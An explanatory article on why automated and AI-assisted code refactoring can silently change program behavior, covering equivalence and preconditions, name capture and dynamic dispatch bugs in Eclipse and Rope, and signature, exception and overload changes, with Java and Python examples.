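# Reliability of AI-assisted and automated code refactoring: how automated edits silently break programs

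## What must stay the same when code is refactored?

Refactoring means restructuring code without changing what the program does. Programmers rename methods, split long functions, move code between classes and merge duplicate passages to make the code easier to read and extend. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (Gheyi, Melo and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that over 40% of developers refactor daily. Tools have done part of this work since the 1990s. Older tools follow hand-written rules, while newer ones use language models, which are AI models trained on text and code, to write the edited program. Both kinds sometimes produce a program that behaves differently from the original.

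A small Java class shows what a correct edit looks like.

```java
class Order {
    int calc(int price, int count) { return price * count; }
    int invoice() { return calc(4, 3); }
}
```

Suppose a programmer finds the name `calc` too vague and renames the method `total`. The edit touches two places:

```java
class Order {
    int total(int price, int count) { return price * count; }
    int invoice() { return total(4, 3); }
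}
```

`invoice()` returns 12 both before and after the edit. If the programmer had changed only the declaration, the call to `calc` would have had nothing to refer to, and the Java compiler would have rejected the class. Martin Fowler, the software engineer whose 1999 book *Refactoring* made the technique popular, wrote in *Is Changing Interfaces Refactoring* (2007) that changing an interface is a refactoring as long as all the callers change too.

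Updating every call to a renamed method requires finding all the callers, which may not be possible. A program may call a method by reflection, looking it up at run time by a name stored as text, and that text may not exist until the program assembles it. Callers may also be in other people's code. Fowler counts an interface published for such callers as part of the system's observable behavior, so renaming a published method is not a refactoring, even if the programmer updates every local call. Programmers call an edit that stops outside callers from working a breaking change.

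Larger restructurings consist of many small steps. In *A Survey of Software Refactoring*, Mens and Tourwé (2004) need over 20 elementary refactorings to redesign even a toy program with three document classes. Fowler argues for small steps because each is less likely to go wrong and the system keeps working between them.

### Observable behavior

The original definition of behavior preservation, from Opdyke's 1992 University of Illinois doctoral thesis *Refactoring Object-Oriented Frameworks*, requires that a program called with the same inputs before and after the edit give the same outputs. Opdyke pictured a circle drawn around the affected code. Anything inside may change as long as the results, including side effects, look the same from outside. Gheyi and colleagues use a more detailed definition, in which client code run unchanged against the original and refactored programs must get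 the same return values, printed output, thrown exceptions and externally visible changes of state.

Neither list includes timing, which is reasonable for most software. A payroll report can take a few milliseconds longer without causing problems. But Mens and Tourwé point out that real-time software has to preserve execution times, and embedded software may have to preserve memory use and power consumption. Timing can also affect ordinary output. XP123's *Limits of Refactoring* describes a program that reads the clock before and after computing `3*a + 3*b` and prints "fast" if little time has passed. Rewriting the expression as `3*(a + b)` is algebraically valid but may change what the program prints.

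Concurrency causes a similar problem. In another of XP123's examples, a program sets `x` to 1, does some unrelated work, and then copies `x` into `y`. A second thread may set `x` to 2 before the copy. An edit that sets `y` to 1 immediately is legal, because no program may rely on a particular interleaving of threads. The edit still changes the program's behavior, because `y` can no longer end up as 2, as it sometimes did before.

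It is harder to say whether log messages and exception text must stay the same, because this output mostly serves the programmers themselves. Even renaming `calc` to `total` can change some of it, since Java's error trace will list the new name if the method fails. A person can still follow the trace, but a script that sorts crash reports by method name stops working. Similarly, changing an exception's wording breaks code that inspects that wording to decide whether to retry.

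The Code Whisperer's *What is refactoring* (2022) attributes disputes about what counts as "observable" behavior to a failure to specify the observer. The word could mean observable by one particular person, by any reasonable observer, or by every possible observer, but the last meaning would make refactoring impossible. The essay instead defines refactoring as preserving the behavior that the project community cares about. Tools have trouble applying this definition because source code rarely records who depends on, for example, a log line. A workable rule is to always preserve outputs, exceptions, stored state and other external effects, and to preserve timing and message wording wherever a person or program relies on them.

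Working programmers often define refactoring even more loosely. In *A Field Study of Refactoring Challenges and Benefits*, Kim, Zimmermann and Nagappan (2012) surveyed 328 Microsoft engineers who had used the word "refactor" in their change comments. When asked to define the term, 46% did not mention preserving behavior. One engineer remarked that refactoring usually happens while adding features or fixing bugs. In those cases, a change in behavior may be intentional, so it does not by itself prove a fault.

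### Equivalence, and why no procedure can decide it

Write *B(P, x)* for everything observable when program *P* runs on input *x*, and *D* for the set of permitted inputs. The original program *P* and the edited program *P′* are equivalent if

*B(P, x) = B(P′, x)* for every *x* in *D*.

The arguments about timing and log messages concern what belongs in *B*, but the choice of *D* matters just as much. An edit that goes wrong only for negative quantities is harmless if no caller can pass one. For a library, *D* has to cover every program that might call it. *Program Equivalence in an Untyped, Call-by-value Lambda Calculus with Uncurried Recursive Functions* (2022) therefore requires the refactored code to be indistinguishable from the original in any environment.

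No general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent in this sense. For any program *Q*, we can write a program *P* that prints "done" and stops, and a program *P′* that first runs *Q*, hiding whatever *Q* does, and then prints "done". *P* and *P′* are equivalent exactly when *Q* eventually finishes. A procedure that could decide equivalence for every pair of programs could therefore decide, for every program, whether it finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that. Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial question about what programs do.

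This rules out a universal checker, but *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs* (2025) notes that equivalence can still be decided for much real-life code. A tool that has to handle whatever program a user opens still needs a way around the general problem. It can check a sufficient condition, which guarantees equivalence when it holds, or it can sample the program's behavior.

Philipps and Rumpe, in *Roots of Refactoring*, give an example of a sufficient condition from an older program-transformation project in Munich. A rule allows *E + E* to become *2\*E*, provided that *E* has no side effects and always yields the same value. `3+3` may therefore become `2*3`, but the rule does not apply to `(i++)+(i++)`, because each `i++` increases `i`, or to the sum of two calls to a random-number generator, because the calls may return different values.

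Sampling means running the program on some inputs and looking at the results. A single difference between the old and new versions proves they are not equivalent, but matching results on a finite set of inputs do not guarantee a match on the rest. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends describing passing tests as evidence of tested behavior only. In software engineering, an oracle is any procedure that decides whether an edited program is still correct. Examples include test suites and comparisons of old and new outputs, and Gheyi and colleagues try using language models as oracles. Oracles can also wrongly reject a correct edit. Mens and Tourwé mention tests that fail after a faultless refactoring because they depended on the old structure.

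### Preconditions, from Opdyke to Fowler

Opdyke based automated refactoring on sufficient conditions. A tool checks preconditions before an edit because the edit is safe only if they hold. Mens and Tourwé give the example of moving a method `print` from a class `ASCIIDoc` to a class `Printer`. Both classes must exist, `ASCIIDoc` must implement `print`, and `Printer` must not already have a method with the same signature (name, parameters and return type). In their example it does, so the programmer has to rename `print` before moving it.

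Opdyke thought it almost trivial to show that the preconditions for most refactorings are enough to preserve behavior. For a few refactorings, however, whether a precondition holds is undecidable in general. He also excluded programs that depend on how objects are laid out in memory, as C++ programs can. When a tool cannot establish the exact condition, it has to check a stricter one, and Mens and Tourwé observe that these stricter checks rule out many legal refactorings. *Diagnosing Refactoring Dangers* (2024) reports that some preconditions in engines in daily use are too strong and block correct edits, while others are too weak and allow incorrect ones.

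Fowler's 1999 book was written for people refactoring by hand, when few automated tools existed. It describes 72 refactorings, each with a motivation and a series of steps. Philipps and Rumpe complain that it too often leaves the conditions for a safe refactoring implicit. For example, Pull Up Method replaces same-named methods in two subclasses with one in their parent class. This is safe only if the two methods behave alike, which is hard to verify. Fowler relied on frequent testing after edits, whereas Opdyke put the check before the edit. Today's tools differ a good deal in how much of either kind of checking they do.

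### What each kind of tool has to go on

A refactoring engine is the rule-based part of a programming environment, such as Eclipse, IntelliJ IDEA or NetBeans, that carries out operations like Rename or Extract Method. It has the most exact information about the code. Eclipse's *Unleashing the Power of Refactoring* explains that the engine parses source files into syntax trees with resolved bindings, which link each name to the declaration it refers to, and searches the workspace for all references to the element being changed. It can therefore distinguish two unrelated methods that are both called `calc`. However, it can miss callers outside the workspace and names hidden in strings or configuration files.

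A codemod is a small program that applies one fixed pattern of edits across a large body of code, for example to replace an outdated function call in thousands of files. Depending on how its author wrote it, a codemod may use type information or match only the shape of the code. One that matches only shape handles every call that looks like `x.calc()` the same way.

Language models work from the text they are given, so a model that receives one file has no list of the callers in other files. It can also write an edit without first checking the preconditions. Gheyi and colleagues add that a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once and may give different answers to the same request. However, a model can attempt restructurings that nobody has written a rule for.

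A coding agent runs a language model in a loop, where the model reads and edits files, runs commands and proposes changes over many steps. It can search the repository for callers, compile the result and run the tests. The agent has only the information these steps return, so if they don't reveal a caller, it can't take that caller into account any more than a model given a single file could.

### The stages of a refactoring engine

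Refactoring engines differ in detail but share a workflow. *An Empirical Study of Refactoring Engine Bugs* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) divides it into five stages, using the example of Make Static, a refactoring that makes a method belong to the class rather than to individual objects.

1. **Initialization.** The engine sets up the operation and identifies the elements that the programmer wants to change.
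2. **Initial checks.** Quick tests establish whether the operation makes sense at all. Make Static stops here if the selected method is a constructor, the special method that creates an object.
3. **User input.** The programmer supplies what is missing, such as a new name, and picks options.
4. **Final checks.** The engine tests the remaining preconditions, which usually takes longest. Make Static must stop if a subclass overrides the method, that is, replaces it with its own version, because Java does not allow this for static methods.
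5. **Creation of the change.** The engine computes the edits: a new declaration, rewritten calls, updated documentation comments.

According to SciJava's *Class Refactoring*, a copy of Eclipse's programming documentation, a "fatal" result from either round of checks ends the operation. Otherwise the programmer can preview the change, and going back from the preview repeats stages 3 to 5. In practice the last two stages overlap. Eclipse's sample refactoring rewrites the affected files during the final checks, because checking and rewriting need the same search. The last stage then only packages the result.

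Programmers depend on the engine's checks for protection, but these cover only the dangers its developers thought of. Eclipse's tutorial describes its sample refactoring as fully functional but lacking some advanced precondition checks. Even a complete set of checks would not be enough, because the code that performs the edit can have its own bugs.

### Three ways for an edit to fail

When a tool gets an edit wrong, it may crash, which shows the programmer that the refactoring did not finish. It may also complete the edit but leave code that no longer compiles. Compile errors are the most common symptom among the refactoring engine bugs that Wang and colleagues collected, and the compiler reports them automatically, usually with a line number. Languages that look up names only at run time, such as Python, catch fewer of these errors before the program runs. A file containing a call to `calc`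 that the edit missed would load normally, and the program would fail only when it reached that call.

The remaining outcome is a silent behavior change, in which the program still compiles or loads and no tool gives a warning, but the program does something different. Opdyke considered this worse than a program that does not compile. In his example, a class `Sub1` inherits a method `F1` from its parent class, and another method in `Sub1`, `F3`, calls it. `Sub1` also has an unrelated method `F2` with the same parameters. If somebody renames `F2` to `F1`, the program still compiles, but `F3` now calls the renamed method instead of the inherited one. Opdyke found seven program properties that refactorings easily violate. Recompiling would catch violations of six, but it might miss violations of the seventh, which is that references and operations keep the same meaning.

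Silent changes are dangerous because nothing prompts anyone to look for them. Reviewers tend to check an edit less carefully when it is labeled as refactoring. The fault may surface only weeks later, as a wrong figure in a report or bad records in a database, far from the line that caused it.

The faults behind these outcomes fall into a few classes. In wrong name resolution, as in Opdyke's example, a name ends up referring to a different method, variable or class. A signature mismatch occurs when a method's parameters or types change but some caller, often one the tool did not analyze, still uses the old form. A tool can also lose edge cases when it moves or simplifies statements, so that an expression that used to run only under some condition now runs every time. Omitted or invented code is a class specific to language models and coding agents, which write the new version afresh and can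 drop a branch from the original or add a new check.

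## How can a name come to refer to the wrong thing?

Most names in a program are not unique. A large Java project may contain dozens of methods called `get` and hundreds of variables called `i`, so the language needs rules to determine which declaration each use of a name refers to. An edit can make a name on an unchanged line refer to a different declaration, and the program will often still compile.

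### How a language resolves a name

The scope of a declaration is the part of the program where its plain name can refer to it. To resolve a plain variable name `x` inside a Java method, the compiler searches the method's own variables and parameters, then the fields of the class, including inherited ones, then any enclosing class, and finally the imported names. It stops at the first match, so an inner declaration can block access to an outer one of the same name, which is called shadowing.

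Inheritance complicates this, because a subclass can declare a field or method that its parent class already has. A field then hides the inherited field, while a method overrides the inherited method, and Java treats the two differently:

```java
class P           { int f = 1;  int g() { return 1; } }
class Q extends P { int f = 2;  int g() { return 2; } }

P p = new Q();
p.f      // 1
p.g()    // 2
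```

The compiler picks the field from the declared type of `p`, which is `P`. The method depends on the object that `p` holds at run time, which is a `Q`. This is called dynamic dispatch. A call through `super` bypasses it. `super.g()` always runs the version of `g` that the parent class has, so which method runs depends on the class that contains the call.

Python does all of this while the program runs. To find `wl.extend`, it looks in the object `wl`, then in its class, then in the parent classes in order.

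In *Language-Parametric Reference Synthesis (Extended)*, Pelsmaeker, Zwaan and colleagues (2025) describe such rules as a search through a graph. The nodes are scopes, and the links are relations such as "lies inside" and "imports". A name can refer to any declaration the search can reach, and if it reaches several, the language ranks the routes. In one example, a module `B` imports everything from a module `A`, and both `A` and the global scope declare an `x`. A use of `x` in `B` can reach both declarations, but it refers to the one in `A` because the example language ranks imports above enclosing scopes.

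If somebody deleted the `x` in `A`, the same line in `B` would silently refer to the global `x` instead. An edit can also add a declaration that the search finds before the old one, or move the line so that the search starts somewhere else.

### Capture

Renaming is the simplest way to add a declaration in the wrong place. *Renaming Global Variables in C Mechanically Proved Correct* (2016) uses a C program with a global variable `x` and a function `f(int y)` that returns `y + x`. If a tool renames `x` to `y` everywhere, the function returns `y + y`, and both names refer to the parameter, which has captured the reference to the global variable. The same renaming would be harmless if the function returned `y + 1`. The parameter would still shadow the global variable, but the function would contain no reference to the global variable for it to capture.

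The captured name may also be one that the edit leaves alone, as in this Java program from Pelsmaeker and colleagues:

```java
class Base { int x = 1; }              // rename x to y
class Outer {
    int y = 2;
    class Inner extends Base {
        int foo() { return y; }
    }
}
```

Before the edit, `foo` returns 2. `Inner` has no field called `y`, so the search for `y` moves outward to `Outer`. After the edit, `Inner` inherits a `y` from `Base`, the search stops there, and `foo` returns 1. The edit didn't change `Inner` or `Outer`, and `Base` could be in another file. A correct tool has to detect the collision and rewrite the reference as `Outer.this.y`, which explicitly names the field in `Outer`.

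Sometimes a reference can't be rewritten to keep its original meaning after a rename. *Specification, Implementation and Verification of Refactorings* (Schäfer, 2010) gives an example in which a method has a local variable `y` with the value 23 and starts a thread that prints it. The thread's class also has a field `x`. When Eclipse renamed `y` to `x`, the program printed the field's value, 42, instead. Java has no syntax for referring to the local variable when a field hides it, so the only safe response is to refuse the rename.

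Even the longer name that a tool adds can refer to the wrong thing. Another of Schäfer's examples is a class that computes the area of a circle with `PI`, imported from Java's `Math` class, and has its own field `myPI`, set to 3.2. If `myPI` is renamed to `PI`, the `PI` in the area formula refers to the field instead. NetBeans and older versions of IntelliJ IDEA did not detect this. A later version of IntelliJ IDEA did, and wrote `Math.PI` in the formula, which works unless the class also has a field called `Math`. When a name could mean either a variable or a class, Java treats it as the variable, so `Math.PI` then refers to the `PI` of that field. In Schäfer's version the field is an integer, which has no `PI`, so the program does not compile. He notes that small changes to the example would let it compile and misbehave.

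These tool versions are more than 15 years old, and the examples are small and a little contrived. Schäfer defends the examples by arguing that people use refactoring tools on messy code, where odd combinations of names are most likely.

### Make Static: the right method on the wrong object

Renaming is not the only refactoring that has to deal with names. A method that goes through Make Static loses its implicit `this`, the object it was called on, so the tool adds a parameter to carry that object. Wang and colleagues describe an Eclipse bug that this program triggers:

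```java
public class Foo {
    private int counter;
    public Foo(int initialCounter) { counter = initialCounter; }

    void toBeRefactored() {
        new Foo(counter + 10) {
            void toImplement() { toCall(); }
        }.toImplement();
    }
    void toCall() { System.out.println("Counter: " + counter); }

    public static void main(String[] args) {
        Foo foo = new Foo(5);
        foo.toBeRefactored();
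    }
}
```

The expression `new Foo(counter + 10) { ... }` creates an object of an anonymous class, a nameless subclass of `Foo` written on the spot. The program therefore has two objects, the original with a counter of 5 and a new one with a counter of 15. The call to `toCall()` stands inside the anonymous class, so it runs on the new object and prints "Counter: 15". Eclipse rewrites the method like this:

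```java
    static void toBeRefactored(final Foo foo) {
        new Foo(foo.counter + 10) {
            void toImplement() { foo.toCall(); }
        }.toImplement();
    }
```

Changing `counter` to `foo.counter` is correct because that `counter` belonged to the original object. Eclipse wrongly treated `toCall()` as belonging to that object too, and changed a call it should have left alone. The program now prints "Counter: 5", and Eclipse gives no warning.

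The bug is silent here only because both objects have a `toCall` method. If `Foo` lacked the method and the anonymous class extended a different class that had it, `foo.toCall()` would fail to compile. Wang and colleagues tried the example in IntelliJ IDEA 2024.1.2 and found a new bug there too, which the IDE's developers confirmed and fixed.

### Push Down Method: a call that moves

Push Down Method moves a method from a class to one of its subclasses. Gheyi, Ribeiro and Oliveira (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Small Language Models in Detecting Refactoring Bugs*, show Eclipse moving `m` from `B` to `C` in this program:

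```java
class A { int k() { return 10; } }

class B extends A {
    int k() { return 20; }
    int m() { return super.k(); }      // Eclipse moves this line to C
}

class C extends B {
    public static void main(String[] args) {
        System.out.println(new C().m());
    }
}
```

The program prints 10 before the edit and 20 after it because Eclipse copied the line exactly. In `B`, `super` refers to `A`, but in `C` it refers to `B`, which has its own `k`.

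Java has no syntax for calling the grandparent's version of an overridden method. Eclipse could have left a small helper method in `B` that calls `super.k()`, or it could have refused the refactoring. It could have caught the problem with a precondition that checks whether `super` calls in the method would reach the same version from the new position.

### Inline Method: a deletion that uncovers an inherited method

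Oliveira, Ribeiro and Gheyi (2026), in *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models*, found a bug of the opposite kind in Rope, a refactoring library for Python. They reduced the example from TextBlob, a real language-processing project. A simplified version is:

```python
class Word(str):
    pass

class WordList(list):
    def append(self, item):
        if isinstance(item, str):
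            item = Word(item)
        super().append(item)

    def extend(self, items):           # Rope deletes this method
        for e in items:
            self.append(e)

wl = WordList()
wl.extend(["hello", "world"])
print([type(w).__name__ for w in wl])
```

`WordList` is a list that converts every string it receives into a `Word`. The program prints `['Word', 'Word']`. Inline Method should replace each call to `extend` with the method's body, here a loop that calls `wl.append(e)`, and then delete the method. Rope deleted the method but left the call in place.

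In many programs, that mistake would stop execution at the call. But `WordList` inherits from Python's built-in `list`, which has its own `extend`. Python no longer finds `extend` in `WordList`, so it uses the one in `list`. That method adds the strings without calling the custom `append`, and the program prints `['str', 'str']`.

A `Word` is a kind of string, so most later code would handle the plain strings without an error. The first error might come from a line that uses a feature only a `Word` has, and the message would not point to the deleted method.

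### Rename Field: the same fault, caught by the compiler

Soares, Gheyi and Massoni, in *Automated Behavioral Testing of Refactoring Engines*, give a case in Eclipse 3.7 that ends better:

```java
class A { int f = 1; }
class B extends A { private int n = 2; }   // rename n to f
class C extends B {
    int m() { return super.f; }
}
```

Before the edit, `B` has no field `f`, so `super.f` refers to `A.f` and evaluates to 1. After the edit, the new `B.f` hides `A.f`. Because `B.f` is private, code in `C` cannot access it, and compilation fails with an error that the field `B.f` is not visible.

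Eclipse made the same kind of mistake here as in the silent cases. Without the word `private`, the program would compile and `m` would return 2. A compile error of this kind therefore points to a missing check that can let a refactoring silently change the behavior of other programs. Eclipse could have kept the original meaning by rewriting the reference as `((A) this).f`, which still reaches the field in `A` because Java picks fields by declared type.

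### The same fault from a language model

The bugs above come from engines misusing their table of names and declarations. A language model has no such table unless something supplies one, so it has to infer from the text which occurrences of a name belong together. Suppose a model decides that the parameter `rate` in this Python function should have a clearer name:

```python
rate = 0.20

def tax(price, rate):                  # model renames: def tax(price, tax_rate):
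    return price * rate                # model leaves this line unchanged

print(tax(100, 0.05))
```

The original prints 5.0. After the incomplete renaming, `rate` in the last line of the function no longer matches a parameter, so Python uses the global variable and prints 20.0. If the program had no global `rate`, the call would stop with an error. A missed occurrence is silent only if an outer scope declares the same name.

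In *RefactorAssist*, Cordeiro, Noei and Zou (2026) had language models refactor methods and classes from ten open-source Java projects, ran the projects' tests, and examined 300 failures by hand. Inconsistent renaming and variables used outside their scope together caused 23% of them. Some renamings broke references, while others led to logical mismatches or run-time errors. *SWE-Refactor* (2026), a collection of real Java refactorings for testing models, also reports undefined variables among the errors in a sample of failed attempts.

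Samples like the one in *RefactorAssist* contain only faults that a compiler or test exposed. A renaming that made a name refer to a different variable in code that no test runs would have counted as a success. The models also date from 2024 and are much weaker than current ones, so the figures are a poor guide to how often these errors happen now.

The cause of these errors is also uncertain. Cordeiro and colleagues attribute the scope errors to the models' poor grasp of scoping rules and of dependencies elsewhere in the project. When they gave a repair system related code from the rest of the project, it fixed slightly fewer of the remaining failures than it did without that code, though the difference was not statistically significant for the best-performing setup. If missing information were the main problem, the extra code should have helped. However, their edits stayed within one method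 or class, where distant code may matter less.

The missing table matters more in larger edits. *RefactorPlatform* (2026) examined 414 failed attempts by coding agents to refactor whole repositories and found that the main obstacle was carrying a change through to every place that depends on it. The agents often made the local edit correctly but didn't update the calls elsewhere.

A text search of the repository for a name returns every occurrence of those letters, whatever they refer to. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) points out that finding all uses of a method requires distinguishing method calls from variable names and handling several methods that share a name. Its agent, OpenDev, can therefore use language servers, programs that analyze a project and can report where it uses a given symbol. One of OpenDev's tools uses them to rename a symbol across the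 whole workspace.

A language server supplies something close to the engine's table, but it can be incomplete. *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?* (2026) tested renames of six helper functions, each used in two to six files. Pyright, a language server for Python, returned only the declaration when the agent requested references before the server had opened the other files. The same happened with a TypeScript function used across 108 files, until the server had spent about ten seconds building its index. The server reported no error in either case. An agent that relies on such a result will rename the declaration and leave every caller with the old name.

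Opening all 19 files of a small Python project and waiting for the language server to settle took about 15 seconds per task, and larger projects take longer. Even then, the server omits mentions in comments because it doesn't count them as references. This doesn't affect how the program behaves, but it can leave a function's old name in the documentation. Combining text search with a language server gives better coverage than either alone, provided the agent identifies which of the extra matches are unrelated.

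### A rule for names

The faults above suggest a rule: every name must refer to the same declaration before and after the edit. Write *decl(P, r)* for the declaration that a reference *r* resolves to in program *P*. For an original program *P* and an edited program *P′*, the rule requires

*decl(P′, r) = decl(P, r)* for every reference *r* that survives the edit.

*A Comprehensive Approach to Naming and Accessibility in Refactoring Java Programs* (Schäfer, Thies and colleagues, 2011) proposes a plausible test of whether a renaming is correct. Every name must still refer to the same declaration as before, and a renamed declaration counts as the same one. Some experimental engines enforce this test directly. It gives the following results for the four tool bugs.

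| Refactoring | Reference | Declaration before | Declaration after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make Static | `toCall()` | `Foo.toCall` | `Foo.toCall` |
| Push Down Method | `super.k()` | `A.k` | `B.k` |
| Inline Method | `wl.extend(...)` | `WordList.extend` | `list.extend` |
| Rename Field | `super.f` | `A.f` | `B.f` |

The rule catches three of the four bugs. To catch Rope's bug, a tool applying the rule would first have to work out that `wl` holds a `WordList`. This is easy in the example but can be impossible in Python code that receives the object from elsewhere.

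Make Static passes the test even though the output changes, because the call reaches the same method but on a different object. The original `toCall()` is short for `this.toCall()`, where `this` refers to the new object, but `foo` in the edited version refers to the original one. To catch this error, the rule has to cover the object as well as the method.

Dynamic dispatch can also make a call run the wrong method. Soares and colleagues describe a program in which a class `A` has a method `k` that returns 1, and its subclass `B` overrides `k` to return 2. `B` also has a method `m` that calls `super.k()`. Pull Up Method moves `m` into `A`, where `super.k()` would no longer compile because `A`'s parent has no `k`. Eclipse 3.7 changed the call to `this.k()`. The compiler resolves both calls to the `k` declared in `A`, but `this.k()` uses dynamic dispatch, so calling `m` on an object of class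 `B` now runs `B`'s `k`, and the result changes from 1 to 2.

An edit can change which method a call runs without changing the call itself. Schäfer and colleagues give the example of two Java classes in the same package, `A` and its subclass `B`, each with a method `m` that has no access modifier. Such a method is accessible only within its package, so `B.m` overrides `A.m` only while the two classes share a package. If a tool moves `B` to another package, a call to `m` on a `B` object through a variable of type `A` runs `A`'s version instead of `B`'s. Eclipse did not detect the change. IntelliJ IDEA warned only that `A` contains a reference to `B`, which does not identify the problem.

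Some references don't appear as names in the source. Python calls a method named `__new__` whenever it creates an object, so the expression `Word("hello")` depends on that method without mentioning it. Oliveira and colleagues found that Rope allowed users to rename the `__new__` method of TextBlob's `Word` class to `tags`. Every name written in the program could keep its declaration, but Python would stop using the custom code for creating a `Word`. The rule that every name must keep its declaration also misses names stored in strings. An edit can also change a program's behavior while all its names stay correct, for example by swapping two statements that have to run in a certain order.

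In other cases the rule is too strict. Encapsulate Field replaces direct uses of a field with calls to methods that read and write it, so the references have to change. A tool has to identify the intended changes and keep everything else fixed.

Tools can also be stricter than the rule requires. Schäfer tried renaming a constructor's parameter from `newX` to `x` in a class that had a field `x`. The assignment `x = newX` only needs to become `this.x = x`, a common form in Java constructors. IntelliJ IDEA made that change, but Eclipse and NetBeans rejected the refactoring because of the name collision.

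Pull Up Method gives a subtler example of the rule itself being too strict. The 2025 study by Gheyi and colleagues describes two classes, `QueryV1` and `QueryV2`, with identical `doQuery` methods. Both methods call `createQuery`, which each class implements differently. The parent class, `Query`, declares `createQuery` without implementing it. Moving `doQuery` into `Query` removes the duplication, but the call inside it then refers to the declaration in `Query` instead of the implementation in `QueryV1` or `QueryV2`. Read literally, the rule forbids this edit, but dynamic dispatch still selects the right implementation for each object, so the behavior is the same. Eclipse 2.1 gave a related warning, that `doQuery` would lose access to `createQuery`, and its developers later fixed the check.

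For method calls, the tool should instead compare the implementations that can run before and after the edit. This version of the rule accepts the `doQuery` edit and rejects the change from `super.k()` to `this.k()`. But it is harder to apply, because the tool has to determine which classes of object can reach each call, and for a library, some of those classes may be in code it cannot access.

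## How do changed signatures and types break code that the tool does not see?

A call to the right method can still go wrong if an edit has changed what the method expects or returns. A method's signature works as an agreement that callers will supply values of certain types in a certain order and the method will return a value of a certain type. A Java method can also declare exceptions that its callers must handle. Oracle's *Chapter 13. Binary Compatibility*, part of the Java language specification, describes the accessible members of a class as a contract with the users of that class.

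A tool that changes a function's signature also has to update every call to that function. If it misses one, the outcome depends on the kind of change and on whether anything checks the call before it runs.

### What the compiler catches

Compiled Java code contains a copy of the signature of every method it calls, and Java looks for an exact match when the program runs. For a compiled caller, changing a parameter's type or the return type is therefore the same as deleting the method and adding a new one. If nobody recompiles the caller, it stops with a `NoSuchMethodError`, usually when it first reaches the call. Microsoft describes the same effect in .NET, where adding a parameter to a library method makes older compiled callers fail with a `MissingMethodException`.

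| Edit | Java caller, recompiled | Java caller, not recompiled | Python caller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required parameter added, or parameter removed | Compile error | `NoSuchMethodError` | `TypeError` when the call runs |
| Two parameters of the same type swapped | No warning | No warning | No warning |
| Return type changed | Compile error if the caller's code does not fit the new type | `NoSuchMethodError` | Error only if a later operation fails |
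| Public method deleted | Compile error | `NoSuchMethodError` | `AttributeError` when the call runs |
| Declared exceptions changed | Compile error in some cases | No warning | Python has no such declarations |

The errors in the table appear only if no other method fits the call. If a parent class has a matching method, the call silently runs that method instead, as happened when Rope deleted `extend`.

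Callers can also compile against a new return type but receive a different value. *Does Refactoring Break Tests and to What Extent?* (Kashiwa, Shimizu et al., 2021) describes a case from jsoup, a Java library for HTML. Its method `previousElementSiblings()` returned a `List<Element>` of the elements before a given one, in page order. A developer changed the return type to `Elements`, jsoup's own list type, and callers still compiled, but the new version listed the nearest element first. A test that checked the order failed, and the developers fixed the method only after they had merged the change.

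### Exceptions that the caller no longer catches

Java distinguishes checked exceptions, which a caller must either catch or declare, from unchecked ones, which it may ignore. Jackson, a widely used Java library for reading and writing JSON data, moved its parsing errors from the first group to the second. In version 2 they were a kind of `IOException`, which is checked. The project's developers planned the change for version 3 in *Major refactoring for Jackson 3.0*. It affects code like this:

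```java
try {
    String text = Files.readString(path);
    return mapper.readValue(text, Order.class);
} catch (IOException e) {
    return Order.EMPTY;
}
```

With Jackson 2, a malformed file produces an empty order, but after the move to Jackson 3 the `catch` block no longer catches parsing errors, so the exception passes to the caller and may end the program. The Java compiler would reject the `catch (IOException e)` block if nothing inside the `try` could throw that exception, but `Files.readString` still can, so the code compiles.

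Groovy, a language related to Java, does not enforce checked exceptions. Pricefx, which sells pricing software, labels the change "SILENT" in its *IM 8.1.0* upgrade guide and warns that the old `catch` block in Groovy code becomes dead code.

### Two integers in the wrong order

Suppose a tool reorders the parameters of this method:

```java
static int left(int stock, int sold) { return stock - sold; }   // before
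static int left(int sold, int stock) { return stock - sold; }   // after

left(100, 30)    // the tool changes this call to left(30, 100)
left(80, 25)     // the tool misses this call
```

The first call returns 70 before and after the edit. The second returned 55 before the edit but now returns −55, because it passes 80 as `sold` and 25 as `stock`. The compiler doesn't catch this because it checks only that the call passes two integers to a method that takes two. Callers compiled before the edit also run without an error, because the parameter types are still in the same order. Microsoft's *Change rules for compatibility* forbids changing the order of parameters in .NET's public methods.

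Programmers also make this mistake by hand. In *Detecting argument selection defects* (2017), Rice, Aftandilian and colleagues searched 200 million lines of Google's Java code and 10 million lines from elsewhere for calls with the wrong argument. They found some even in mature projects such as OpenJDK, the main open-source version of Java, and report that the risk rose markedly for methods with more than five arguments. *Out of Sight, Out of Place* (2020) reports 154 confirmed cases of swapped arguments in 417 million lines of C and C++. These mistakes are therefore rare in released code, but neither search measured how often refactoring causes them.

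Such searches can use the names programmers choose. Rice's *Class ArgumentSelectionDefectChecker* documents a check that compares the argument names in a call with the parameter names. If a different order would match better, the programmer may have swapped the arguments. This would catch a call that the tool missed if it were written as `left(stock, sold)`, but not as `left(80, 25)`, because those arguments have no names to compare.

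### An overload that captures existing calls

Java allows several methods with the same name if their parameters differ, which is called overloading. The compiler picks the most specific version that fits each call, so adding a version can redirect calls that nobody edited. OpenJDK gives an example, shortened here:

```java
class Lib {
    double foo(double d) { return d * 2.0; }
    double foo(long n)   { return (double) (n * 2L); }   // new
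}

long n = 5_000_000_000_000_000_000L;
new Lib().foo(n)     // before: 1.0E19    after: -8.446744073709552E18
```

Before the edit, the only `foo` takes a `double`, a number type with a very large range. Java converts `n` to a `double` and then multiplies it by 2. After the edit, Java calls `foo(long)` instead because it matches the call more closely. This version multiplies `n` by 2 before any conversion to `double`, and the result exceeds the largest value a `long` can hold, about 9.2 × 10¹⁸, and wraps around to a negative number.

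A refactoring can add such an overload by renaming another method to `foo`. If `Lib` already had a `foo(int)`, widening its parameter to `long` would also capture the same calls.

Java's own library made a similar change when it added a `BigDecimal` constructor that takes a `long`. Programs that had passed `long` values to the `double` constructor switched to the new one when they were recompiled. The two constructors can give different results because a `double` cannot represent every large whole number exactly.

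The wrong behavior may appear long after the edit. In an example from Oracle's specification, a program calls `out(2)` when the only available method is `out(float)`, which prints "float". After somebody adds `out(int)`, the compiled program still prints "float". It prints "int" only after somebody recompiles it, perhaps months later for an unrelated reason.

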